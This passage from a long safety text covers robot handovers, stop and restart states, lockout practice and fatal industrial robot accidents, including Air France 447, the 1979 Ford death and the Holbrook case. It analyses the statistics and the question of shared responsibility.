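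The robot also has to show when it is ready, which it could do with a lamp on the gripper. The signal would have to be reliable, since a worker who learns that green means "take it" will pull when the lamp is green, even if the robot is not ready.

The integrator sets the load threshold and the delay, and the worker cannot perceive either. If the gripper drops a housing because the threshold is wrong, blaming the worker for a weak grip would be unreasonable. The worker can fairly be expected to take the housing with the whole hand and to report a gripper that lets go too early.

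### Air France 447

A handover can fail even when trained people take the controls immediately, as happened on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French civil aviation safety investigators (BEA), reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

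The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent speeds and disconnected the autopilot, then the automatic thrust control.

| Time after autopilot disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds; the pilot flying announces that he has the controls, then steers sharply and raises the nose |
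| 11 s | The other pilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again; the aircraft has climbed and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 1 min 32 s | The other pilot takes control; the pilot flying takes it back without announcing it |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
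| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. None of the three pilots ever identified the stall.

The crew received many signals but little explanation. The autopilot alarm meant that they had to fly, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeed measurements. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm, which signals a departure from the selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the display disappeared and returned several times, and at one point they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

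The stall warning was also misleading later in the descent. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle measurements as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. The alarm could therefore start after a correct action and stop after a wrong one. By then, according to BEA, it was probably too late to recover.

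The last step of the handover, confirming who has control, failed as well. A pilot could not easily see what the other was doing with the small sidestick beside his seat. Neither said clearly what he was trying to do, and near the end both were moving their sticks at once. The captain had also left without explicitly telling the two copilots together which of them would replace him.

BEA attributes only part of this to the equipment. The first nose-up movement may have been a startled reaction, but the investigators could not fully explain why the pilot continued it. The aircraft responded normally to the controls until it stalled, and following the other pilot's repeated requests to descend would have been enough to manage the situation in the short term. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. Crews in earlier incidents had also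 failed to apply that procedure, and many had thought the stall warning was false. BEA concluded that the industry's safety model wrongly assumed that a surprised crew would first stabilise the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure.

### What carries over to cars and robots

The accident supports the distinction between taking the controls and regaining awareness. The pilot responded almost at once, which was an excellent takeover by the measure used in most car studies. The crew still did not understand the problem 46 seconds later, when the continuous stall warning began. That is far longer than the 10 seconds in Regulation 157, but extra time helps only if the person can use it to find out what is wrong.

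It also suggests that a takeover request should state the reason for the request. Regulation 157 requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which shows the driver what to do. Explanatory text is allowed but not required. A message such as "Lane markings missing" would take a moment to read and might save the driver a longer search for the problem. But a long list of faults could distract the driver from the road, as the stream of messages probably distracted the pilots.

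One accident cannot show how often handovers fail. In the earlier incidents known to Airbus and Air France, the aircraft stayed close to their intended paths despite losing airspeed information. The accident also does not establish how long drivers need to take over, since they have less training and less time than pilots but usually face a simpler problem. A car approved under Regulation 157 also keeps driving itself during an ordinary takeover request, whereas the A330's autopilot disconnected as the alarm sounded.

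The most important difference is that an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for its crew to understand the situation, while an arm at a bench usually can. This is why the worker can safely respond by releasing an enabling device, but the pilots could not have depended on releasing the controls. If the arm stops with a housing in its gripper, nobody needs to take over within 10 seconds. The display should show why the arm stopped and whether the gripper is still holding the housing, so the worker knows before reaching for it.

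## Stopping, restarting and falling back to safety

An arm at a bench can wait for people because it has a usable **fallback state**, the condition a machine puts itself in when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. For the arm, that state is almost always standing still. The scanner, the enabling device and the stop button all protect people by stopping it.

These safeguards therefore work only if the arm does no harm by standing still and stays still until everyone is out of its way. Several workers have died because an arm moved while they were still in its way.

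### Ways for an arm to stand still

A robot arm looks the same whatever is keeping it still, but the reason it isn't moving determines what a worker can safely do near it.

| State | What brings it about | Drive power | What a worker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in its program | The program, for example until a sensor detects a part | On | Only what would be safe if the arm moved at once |
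| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a scanner or gate switch | Off, or on with the standstill monitored | Enter for a task that the risk assessment allows |
| Emergency stop | A person who presses the button | Off once the arm has stopped | Help anyone in danger |
| Monitored standstill | The control system, when the task needs the arm to hold still | On | Take a housing or grip the guiding handle |
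| Isolation | The person about to do the work, who switches off the energy and locks the switch | Off and locked | Clean, repair or change parts |

The emergency stop may be less reliable than the protective stop. Under the 2025 standard, it needs performance level c, while the protective stop needs level d, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. At the lower limits of those levels, the emergency stop could fail dangerously three times in a million hours and the protective stop once. The difference makes sense because the emergency stop is only a backup, while the protective stop has to work every time a person comes too close.

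Neither stop is enough for repairs, because a colleague can reset it. US workplaces usually isolate machines by **lockout/tagout**, in which workers disconnect the energy and fix a padlock and a warning tag to the switch. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* explains that workers also have to release stored energy, which can remain in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders. A padlock on the switch would have prevented an accident OSHA describes, in which someone knocked a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

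Some faults are visible only while the robot is running, so people may need to work inside the safeguarded space with the power on. OSHA says the robot should be in manual mode during this work. During programming in this mode, its speed must not exceed 250 mm/s.

### Monitored standstill as a general function

In a monitored standstill, the motors stay powered and a safety function checks that the arm does not move. The 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, listed this as one of four methods of collaboration, alongside hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. It was then called "safety-rated monitored stop".

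The 2025 standard has three methods instead of four. Part 1 now lists monitored standstill among the general safety functions, next to speed monitoring and the enabling function. The contents published by ISO (2025) show the same arrangement in Part 2. Hartmann and colleagues also describe this move, although one of their tables still matches the four old methods to the three new clauses.

The new place suits it better because almost every shared task, from hand guiding to passing a housing, needs the arm to hold still at some point. EU machinery law has a similar concept, the "operational stop", for machines that need to stop without losing power. An annex to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), links this requirement to the clauses on monitored standstill and protective stops.

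At the bench, a monitored standstill is enough protection for taking a housing, which puts a hand near the gripper for a second or two. Replacing the gripper's jaws requires more protection because it keeps both hands there for 20 minutes and may involve disconnecting the sensors that the safety function uses.

### Who confirms that the cell is empty

A **restart interlock** prevents a stopped machine from restarting just because the cause of the stop is gone. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the safety functions that the 2025 edition added to Part 1.

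1. Someone opens the gate or crosses a light beam, and the robot makes a protective stop.
2. The person leaves and closes the gate. The robot stays still.
3. Someone checks that nobody is inside and presses a reset button outside the cell.
4. Someone gives a separate command to start.

The interlock can check that the gate is closed, but a person still has to check that the cell is empty unless sensors cover every place someone could stand. The scanner at the bench might provide that coverage for a colleague who walks past, but a large cell full of racks and fixtures has many places where sensors could miss someone.

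On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old employee went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. A coworker who did not know that anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the employee, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. The coworker had the authority to reset the machine but apparently no reliable way to tell whether the enclosure was empty. Under the consistency rule, an employer should not make the person at the panel responsible for checking that the enclosure is empty unless the layout lets them see all of it.

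Personal locks make the check much easier because the person at the panel only has to look for a padlock. Everyone who enters hangs one on the gate's interlock key, so nobody can put the key back and restart the robot until the last person has come out. But the method fails if someone doesn't add their lock. Michigan State University investigated the death of a worker who had not put a lock on the gate key and was kneeling in front of a parts rack when a transfer robot started. Coworkers found the gate closed, the key inserted and the cycle in automatic.

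People skip the lock partly because the job seems too short to justify it. OSHA warns that pressure to resume production can lead people to miss shutdown steps or overlook where their colleagues are. When supervisors walk into a live cell themselves, a new operator has little reason to think the lock matters. In June 2016, several employees, including two supervisors, entered a robot cell at an Alabama car parts plant to deal with a sensor fault. A robot arm started unexpectedly and fatally injured a 20-year-old machine operator, according to the *Decision and Order* of OSHRC, the US commission that reviews OSHA's penalties. Prosecutors said OSHA's rules required the employer to cut off the energy even for clearing a sensor fault, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023).

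### The restart that the victim requested

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell in the United States to adjust a sensor. The employee then asked the operator to restart the equipment so that the employee could watch it run and confirm that the fault was gone. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the employee entered one robot's pod. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in position, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives this account and cites OSHA accident record 104653.015 as its only source.

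A restart interlock would not have prevented this death, since the restart was deliberate and both people knew about it. The missing protection was one against entering while the robots were running. It is unclear from the account whether the pod had a gate or scanner that should have stopped the robot. It is also unclear why the employee went in, though perhaps something about the sensor was hard to see from outside. The two good cycles were evidence that the repair had worked, but they may also have made the robots seem predictable enough to approach.

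An employer can plan for technicians' need to look closely at the robots. A window or camera lets a technician watch from outside while the robot runs at full speed. If the technician has to be inside, the robot can run slowly in manual mode while the technician holds the enabling device. Relying only on an agreement that the operator will stop the robots before anyone enters is weaker, because it fails if either the operator or the technician forgets.

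Sensors were involved in all four deaths. The 2018 and 2024 victims were each working on a sensor, the group in Alabama was dealing with a sensor fault, and coworkers in Michigan said the transfer robot had trouble when its sensors did not detect a part on the rack. In another accident described by OSHA, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode and appeared stopped. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal the robot had been waiting for, so it resumed its path and struck the worker. These few cases cannot show how common such accidents are, but any risk assessment should list a robot waiting for a sensor signal as a separate hazard.

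### When standing still does harm

Even a stop that lasts can hurt someone. If the arm traps a hand against the bench top and its brakes lock, it may keep pressing. With the hand stiffness used earlier, 75 N/mm, a force of 140 N compresses the tissue by about 2 mm. The arm would need to back off only that far to relieve the pressure, but it has no drive power after an emergency stop.

Part 1 and Part 2 of the robot standard therefore both have clauses on moving a robot without drive power and require the handbook to cover it. Usually, a control releases the brakes so that people can push the arm by hand. A joint that carries weight may drop when its brake opens, so someone has to support the arm first, and workers need to learn this before anyone is trapped. In the Michigan case, coworkers tried to use the robot's control panel to move it off the victim, but could not.

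Gravity causes a related problem when power fails, so cutting the power is a good fallback only for a machine that stays where it is without power. OSHA notes that an arm can drop onto a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure, and a suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 now requires the manufacturer to keep the arm in a safe position during a power failure and to explicitly address gravity and stored energy.

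### The car's minimal-risk manoeuvre

A car stopped in a motorway lane needs no power to stay there, but other traffic can hit it. In 2024, two Fords driving hands-free crashed into stationary vehicles. So if a driver ignores a takeover request, an automated car performs a **minimal-risk manoeuvre**, a planned way to reach the least dangerous stop available.

Under UN Regulation 157, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A car approved to change lanes may also move to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder, if it can do so safely. From 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds and 163 m. If the car kept its speed for the 10 seconds after the takeover request and then braked, it would stop about 520 m from where the request began. Gradual braking gives drivers behind more time to react than an emergency stop would. Afterwards,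 the car may not drive off until a person acts, much like a robot behind a restart interlock.

The hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but a car with a fault may be unable to reach it. Changing lanes requires working steering and a clear view behind, and the car may be stopping because it has lost one of these. A designer has to plan the fallback around what will still work after each fault, and for some faults the best remaining option will be to stop in the lane.

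Moving to a safer place can also make things worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 6 m. Staying in the lane would have been much safer for her. Cruise later recalled the software to make its cars stay put after similar crashes. No fixed rule to stop or to clear the road is right in every case, because the safer choice depends on whether the car has correctly detected what is around and beneath it.

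### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot has to keep moving slightly to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly 110 times the energy of the moving arm at the bench. A robot 1.7 m tall could also hit someone 1.7 m away as it falls, and the formula for the protective separation distance has no term for this reach.

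Monitored standstill is also hard to apply to a balancing robot. The robot would need a function that allows balancing movements and blocks all others, and its balance control would become safety-critical too. An ordinary robot can usually be made to stop after an electronic fault, but a fault in this robot's balance control could cause the fall that the designer wants to prevent. The robot could sit or kneel before switching off, but this takes time and a working controller, so it is suitable as a routine fallback but not as a response to a sudden fault.

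Existing standards do not fully cover robots that need active control to stay balanced. BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industry. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It will cover balancing robots on legs or wheels in workplaces where public access is prohibited or restricted.

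Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation, with a wider round of comments and votes still to come. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The standard's first part covers only the robot. A second part will cover integration, so the rules that matter most to someone working next to a humanoid will probably come last.

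EU machinery law applies to a product whether or not a specific standard exists for it. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) therefore overstates manufacturers' freedom, at least in the EU, when it says that users of two-legged robots must currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. But without a standard, manufacturers have no agreed test for showing that a robot falls safely, and buyers have no agreed figure for how far away people should stand.

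In practice, the answer has mostly been to keep people and robots apart. In its first commercial warehouse jobs, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit carried containers in a work area that people stayed out of. This is Safety 1.0 applied to a new machine, and it seems right for now. The boundary still has to allow for the robot's height, and people will still have to go in when a robot has fallen or dropped something. They then face the same isolation and restarting problems as workers in any other cell, and a standing robot may also topple when they switch it off.

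### Approved exits when permission is withdrawn

A robot may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with it and nobody is in danger. For example, an employer might discover that a technician approved the wrong program or that an intruder has used someone's login. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that companies should decide beforehand how an autonomous robot ends its task when they withdraw its authorization. Each such ending is an approved **exit state**.

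Physical actions take time, and stopping one halfway can create new risks. Software can often cancel an unfinished transaction and restore the earlier state, but a robot cannot undo lifting a housing. Gill-Lakhowal separates authorization from safety, since an action can be safe but unauthorized.

| Moment when permission ends | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty and nobody is near | Stop at once |
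| The arm is carrying a housing | Lower it into the tray slowly, then stop |
| The worker is taking hold of the housing | Hold still, release it as the worker lifts, then stay still |
| The gripper is just above the bench top | Rise clear of any hand, then stop |

Some of these exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions safety functions, the positions that equipment takes when it fails, and two industrial standards, PackML and ISA-88, which define machine states and control procedures. Companies should check whether these cover every stage of the task. They should also record who approved each exit, how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors, and what authority the robot had throughout.

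A robot with permission to finish a movement can keep moving after its owner has told it to stop, so the exit should have strict limits on time, speed and distance, and a protective or emergency stop should always override it. Within those limits, the approach is consistent with keeping duties with people. The robot has authority for one last movement because a named person approved it in advance, with time to think about where the worker's hands would be.

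Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the plan by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. Random tests are good at finding situations that nobody thought of, but they can easily miss short ones. If a hand could get trapped during only 0.2 s of a 10-second cycle, a random test has a 2% chance of hitting that moment. A hundred tests would miss it 13% of the time, and 149 are needed for a 95% chance of catching it. An integrator who knows about the dangerous moment should test it directly, with a measuring device in place of the hand.

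## What robot injuries show about shared responsibility

US researchers have searched three sets of official records to get a broader picture than a few deaths involving restarts can give. The records show some of the same patterns, but they contain little about work that people and robots deliberately share.

### Three counts

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the reports employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries, such as amputations. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched claims made to Ohio's public workers'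 compensation insurer and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each case, and 1,076 were kept.

| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Deaths, 1992–2017 | Severe injuries, 2015–2022 | Compensation claims, 2001–2020 |
| Count | 41 deaths | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 1,076 claims |
| Share with stationary robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Main gap | Descriptions that use none of the search words | States with their own inspectorates | Most very large employers |

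In 32 of Layne's 41 cases (78%), the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Sanders and colleagues sorted injury reports by task, triggering event and contributing factors. They found that stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly fractured legs and feet. They conclude that workplaces need more guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. An ankle-height scanner, for example, would miss the fingers that stationary robots most often injure.

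The records have large gaps. OSHA's severe injury reports leave out most workplaces in Michigan, which runs its own inspectorate. Yet Michigan and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count, with six each. The Ohio claims include only one death. This may be partly because the claims and Layne's count cover different periods. Another likely reason is that most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, and at least 71% of the deaths Layne found were at employers with more than 100 staff. Layne also expects to have missed cases, partly because the search did not include words such as "manipulator".

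### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio claims

Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the Ohio claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications. This does not mean that three quarters of the injuries came from robots designed to work beside people.

Two reviewers read accounts of one to three sentences and labeled a case collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding. Conventional robots also do all of these behind fences. The reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage in 55% of the claims, or whether it had power in 33%. In another 19%, the robot had no power.

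Many of the injuries also had little to do with a robot's movement. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. Being struck by something or caught in it, the two categories that would usually involve a moving robot, made up 41% of the claims. The 75.7% is best read as the share of injured people who were doing the kind of job that people and robots can share. It is not evidence that collaborative applications are more or less dangerous than fenced ones.

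### Why nobody has a rate per hour

To compare the two, researchers would need the injury rate per hour that people spend within a robot's reach. None of the three studies gives this rate, because no official record contains those hours. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate injuries per employee, because they lacked reliable staff numbers for some employers.

Suppose the worker at the bench spends 2,000 hours a year near the arm and a technician spends 20 hours a year adjusting it. If each is injured once in ten years, the counts are equal, but the technician's injury rate per hour is 100 times the worker's.

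*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a Swedish ratio of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. This ratio accounts for the number of robots but not for how much time people spend near them, so a robot that runs behind a fence all year counts the same as one that hands parts to people all day.

The missing hours also make trends hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Better safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest, but the count would also have fallen if fewer people worked near robots or more large employers insured themselves.

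Employers could collect the missing figure cheaply, because the scanner at the bench already detects when somebody is near. Its controller could add up that time without identifying anyone.

### Jams, repairs and adjustments

Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne found. Seventeen of those 24 descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of deaths involving maintenance may be higher, because earlier descriptions contain less detail. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions from before 2005 and 73% of those from afterwards.

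During production, it is usually clear who does what. The robot moves the parts, and people stay outside the fence or at their side of the bench. A jam suspends this division because someone has to do part of the robot's job by hand, inside its space. The program may still be waiting to finish the interrupted step, and a sensor signal or an unsuspecting colleague can then set the robot moving, as in the restart deaths.

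Sanderson and colleagues describe four deaths in Japan that closely fit this pattern. One person climbed a fence to make a repair, and another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before getting clear of it, and a fourth was still within a robot's reach when a colleague started it. In February 2024, a machine operator at a US cheese manufacturer was crushed to death between a palletizer's sweeper arm and a column. The operator may have gone in to straighten a crooked box, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*.

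With mobile robots, stopping one vehicle does not stop the rest of the fleet. In The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, a person was working on one automated vehicle in 2021 when a second drove up and broke the person's leg with its forks.

The hourly risk of maintenance depends on how much time people spend on it. If maintenance takes up 10% of the time people spend within reach of robots, Layne's figures imply a death rate about 13 times that of other work there. If it takes up half, the rate is only 1.4 times as high. A good fence keeps people away from the robot during production, so nearly all their time near it is spent on maintenance. A large share of deaths during maintenance may therefore partly mean that fences work well during production.

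Collaborative applications will probably have a different pattern, since people are close to the robot all day. Nonfatal injuries are already more evenly split between normal operation and tasks such as repair and setup. In a Swedish series of 36, 15 happened while people were repairing, programming or setting up the robot, and 14 happened during normal operation. The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* describes an injury during an ordinary loading task in 2021, at a station where no light curtain protected the worker.

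### Foreseeable misuse, error and sabotage

People who enter a robot's space to fix something are often breaking a rule, but designers must still allow for this if it counts as foreseeable misuse, meaning use that is unintended but predictable. The examples in ISO 12100 include a reflex when the machine malfunctions, a lapse of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a task, and pressure to keep the machine running. A use can count as foreseeable misuse even if the instructions forbid it, and a ban is often a sign that the designer has already thought of it.

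| | What the person is trying to do | Example at the bench | What the designer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Follow the procedure | Misreads the lamp and reaches for a housing too early | Protection, if the error is predictable |
| Foreseeable misuse | Get the job done in an unintended way | Reaches under the moving arm for a seal | Protection |
| Sabotage | Cause harm or damage | Turns the scanner to the wall so that the arm will hit a colleague | Security measures, such as a login |

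A single careless movement can be both an error and foreseeable misuse, because "error" describes what went wrong for the person and "foreseeable" describes what the designer could have known. Sabotage is different because the person wants the harm. Designers can make sabotage harder, but they cannot treat it as ordinary behaviour.

Calling misuse foreseeable means that the designer has a duty as well as the worker. It does not excuse the misuse, so the worker who reaches under the arm may still be breaching a duty.

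### How often people bypass safeguards

The evidence on people bypassing robot safeguards is old and limited. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, cites two surveys of nonfatal robot injuries. Unauthorised entry into the robot's space accounted for 11.2% of the injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. If the Swedish figure comes from the same 36 accidents, it represents about two people. Both figures are shares of injuries, so they exclude anyone who climbs a fence every day without getting hurt.

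The best-known estimate of how common bypassing is comes from Germany and is not specific to robots. In 2006, the association of industrial accident insurers that later became part of DGUV estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The estimate is two decades old, and a fence around a robot may be harder to defeat than a switch on a lathe. Still, bypassing on that scale is hard to attribute to a few reckless workers.

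People bypassed safeguards mostly for practical reasons. The safeguards slowed them down, blocked their view, or made it hard to set up a machine and find faults. Under ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, designers therefore assess beforehand why someone might bypass a safeguard. They list each task, check whether a person can do it with the safeguard working, and note what the person would gain by bypassing it.

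Suppose seals jam at the bench 12 times a shift. Clearing a jam takes two minutes with the proper stop and restart, but ten seconds with a coat over the scanner. Covering the scanner saves the worker 22 minutes a shift, so the integrator should expect somebody to do it. A restart that takes 15 seconds would remove most of the motive and probably achieve more than another warning sign.

### The storage robot at Ford

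In late January 1979, a one-ton robot that retrieved parts from storage racks killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee in Michigan. Accounts differ on why he was at the racks. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that he had gone to the third level to investigate a malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part because the robot was too slow. Either way, he was doing the robot's normal work or helping it to resume. The robot's arm hit him in the head, and the robot kept working. Layne reports that nobody found him for 30 minutes.

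His family sued Litton, which had designed and built the system, arguing that the system lacked safety mechanisms and even a warning sound. A jury awarded them $10 million, and Litton later settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. According to *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), Litton said Ford had promised to train its employees well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court held that such a promise, even if Ford broke it, was not an agreement to pay Litton's damages.

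If Litton's account of the promise is right, both companies knew before the accident that people might enter while the machine could move. They dealt with the danger by agreeing on a rule for Ford's employees. An alarm or a sensor would have protected Williams whether or not Ford enforced that rule.

In 1985, CDC overlooked this death and called a later one the first documented robot fatality in the United States, although the Ford jury had reached its verdict in 1983. CDC had relied on information available to NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety research.

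### The die-casting robot

The death CDC described happened at a car industry supplier in Michigan. On Saturday 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator was working with a robot that took castings from a machine, cooled them in a tank and put them into a press. He had 15 years' experience in die casting and had completed a one-week course on the robot about a month earlier. His colleagues considered him one of the best at working with the robot.

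A safety rail with an interlocked gate partly enclosed the robot's space, leaving gaps 81 cm and 48 cm wide. The operator got inside, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. According to the CDC, another employee usually did this job while the robot was on hold. The back of the robot pinned the operator against a steel "safety pole" meant to restrict stray movements of the arm. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. After hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, a colleague came to check. Rescuers could not free him with the robot's own control panel and had to fetch another. He died five days later.

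Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated the accident for NIOSH, wrote that the worker's own behaviour may have been the major factor. His training forbade entry during automatic operation, and fellow workers had seen him inside before and warned him. But the investigators found that neither he nor the managers had recognised that the pole was dangerous. They recommended against using such poles, and the company replaced the rail with a fence that closed the gaps.

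### Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a car parts factory in Michigan. She worked on a line where robots welded trailer hitches in six zones separated by movable walls. Prodomax, the integrator, had designed and installed the line. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button at its door and wait for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, and the walls rose to keep neighbouring robots out. The technician then put a lock on the open door. The other zones kept running.

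*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, 2021) describes what most likely happened on 7 July 2015, an account both sides agreed on.

1. A robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall to take a hitch from zone 140. The hitch was misaligned, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the fault. The wall to zone 140 could not rise because the robot was lying across it.
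3. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the robot free. Instead of walking round to that zone's door, she climbed over the wall.
4. Zone 140 therefore still had power, and its other wall, to zone 130, stayed down.
5. After she moved the robot, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture by mistake. A part only had to shift by 4 mm for this to happen.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

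The fault she came to repair had also kept the wall in front of her lowered. Measured from a platform beside it, the wall was only 94 cm high.

Her husband sued. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is liable for harm from misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which depends on whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of it when making the product. Prodomax argued that it had received no reports of climbing and had intended workers to follow the procedure. Judge Jarbou rejected this defence because Prodomax's engineering manager had explained that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people from crossing this way. The ruling let the product liability claims continue without deciding whether the design was defective. Jarbou acknowledged that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

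Within hours of the death, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any one door stopped all the zones involved.

### A restart in Goseong

On 21 September 2026, a contractor's employee in his forties was at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, where staff were testing how a robotic palletizer stacked goods for export. When the machine developed a fault, staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave, according to a press report (Seol, 2026, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*). They then restarted it without noticing that he was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. Police and the labour ministry are investigating.

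The palletizer seems to have been an ordinary industrial machine, not one designed for people to work beside. Its automation was newer than Litton's, but the staff still relied on being told to leave and on someone checking that everyone had.

The victim also worked for a different company than the one running the factory, which makes it easier for each employer to assume that the other has trained him. In Ohio, 114 claims came from temporary help agencies, and 98 of those workers had been placed in manufacturing. NIOSH and OSHA recommend that agencies and host employers state in their contract who is responsible for each safety measure.

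### Whether "human error" explains these deaths

An investigator could find that the victim made an error in at least the 1984 and 2015 cases, but it is more useful to compare who knew of the danger, who had time to remove it and who had a duty to remove it.

| Death | Who knew | Who could have acted in good time | Who had a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1979 | Apparently Litton and Ford, if Ford made the promise | Litton, with an alarm or sensor; Ford, by enforcing the lock-out | Litton for the design; Ford for training and access |
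| Die casting, 1984 | Colleagues knew that he went in; nobody recognised the danger of the pole | The employer, by closing the gaps | The employer for guarding; the operator for staying out |
| Holbrook, 2015 | Prodomax expected climbing; Holbrook knew the procedure | Prodomax, through the program; Holbrook, by using the door | Prodomax for the design; the employer for enforcing lockout; Holbrook for following it |
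| Goseong, 2026 | Staff knew that people had been inside | The employer, with personal locks; whoever restarted the machine | For investigators to establish |

The case for blaming the victim is strongest in Holbrook's death. She was a qualified technician and could have used a safe route with little effort. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports that state inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine. Prodomax said that no designer can guard against a user determined to defeat the safeguards.

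Her decision to climb was one cause of her death, but most of the explanation lies in the low wall, the oversensitive sensors and the program that left the next zone running. An explanation is useful if it identifies something to change, and a person's behaviour on a busy shift is among the hardest things to change. Under the new program, the robot that killed her would have stopped when the door to zone 150 opened, before she reached the wall, keeping her safe whichever way she went.

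The operator's behaviour explains even less of the 1984 death. Colleagues had seen him inside the robot's work area before, and he had come out unharmed. He was killed when he broke the same rule and stood between the robot and a pole that the company should not have had there.

Designers can reasonably reply that hindsight makes one shortcut obvious among the hundreds they had to consider. Their remedies also have drawbacks. If opening any door stops the whole line, each small repair delays production, and somebody may start looking for a way to bypass the doors. These are good reasons not to hold designers liable for every shortcut, but they are weak in Holbrook's case because Prodomax had already identified the shortcut and the change took only hours to make.

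The consistency rule suggests that Holbrook bore some responsibility for not using the door, because she had the authority and the ability to use it. She could hardly have known that a 4 mm shift would bring in a robot from the next zone, so responsibility for that hazard lay with the people who chose the sensors and wrote the program.

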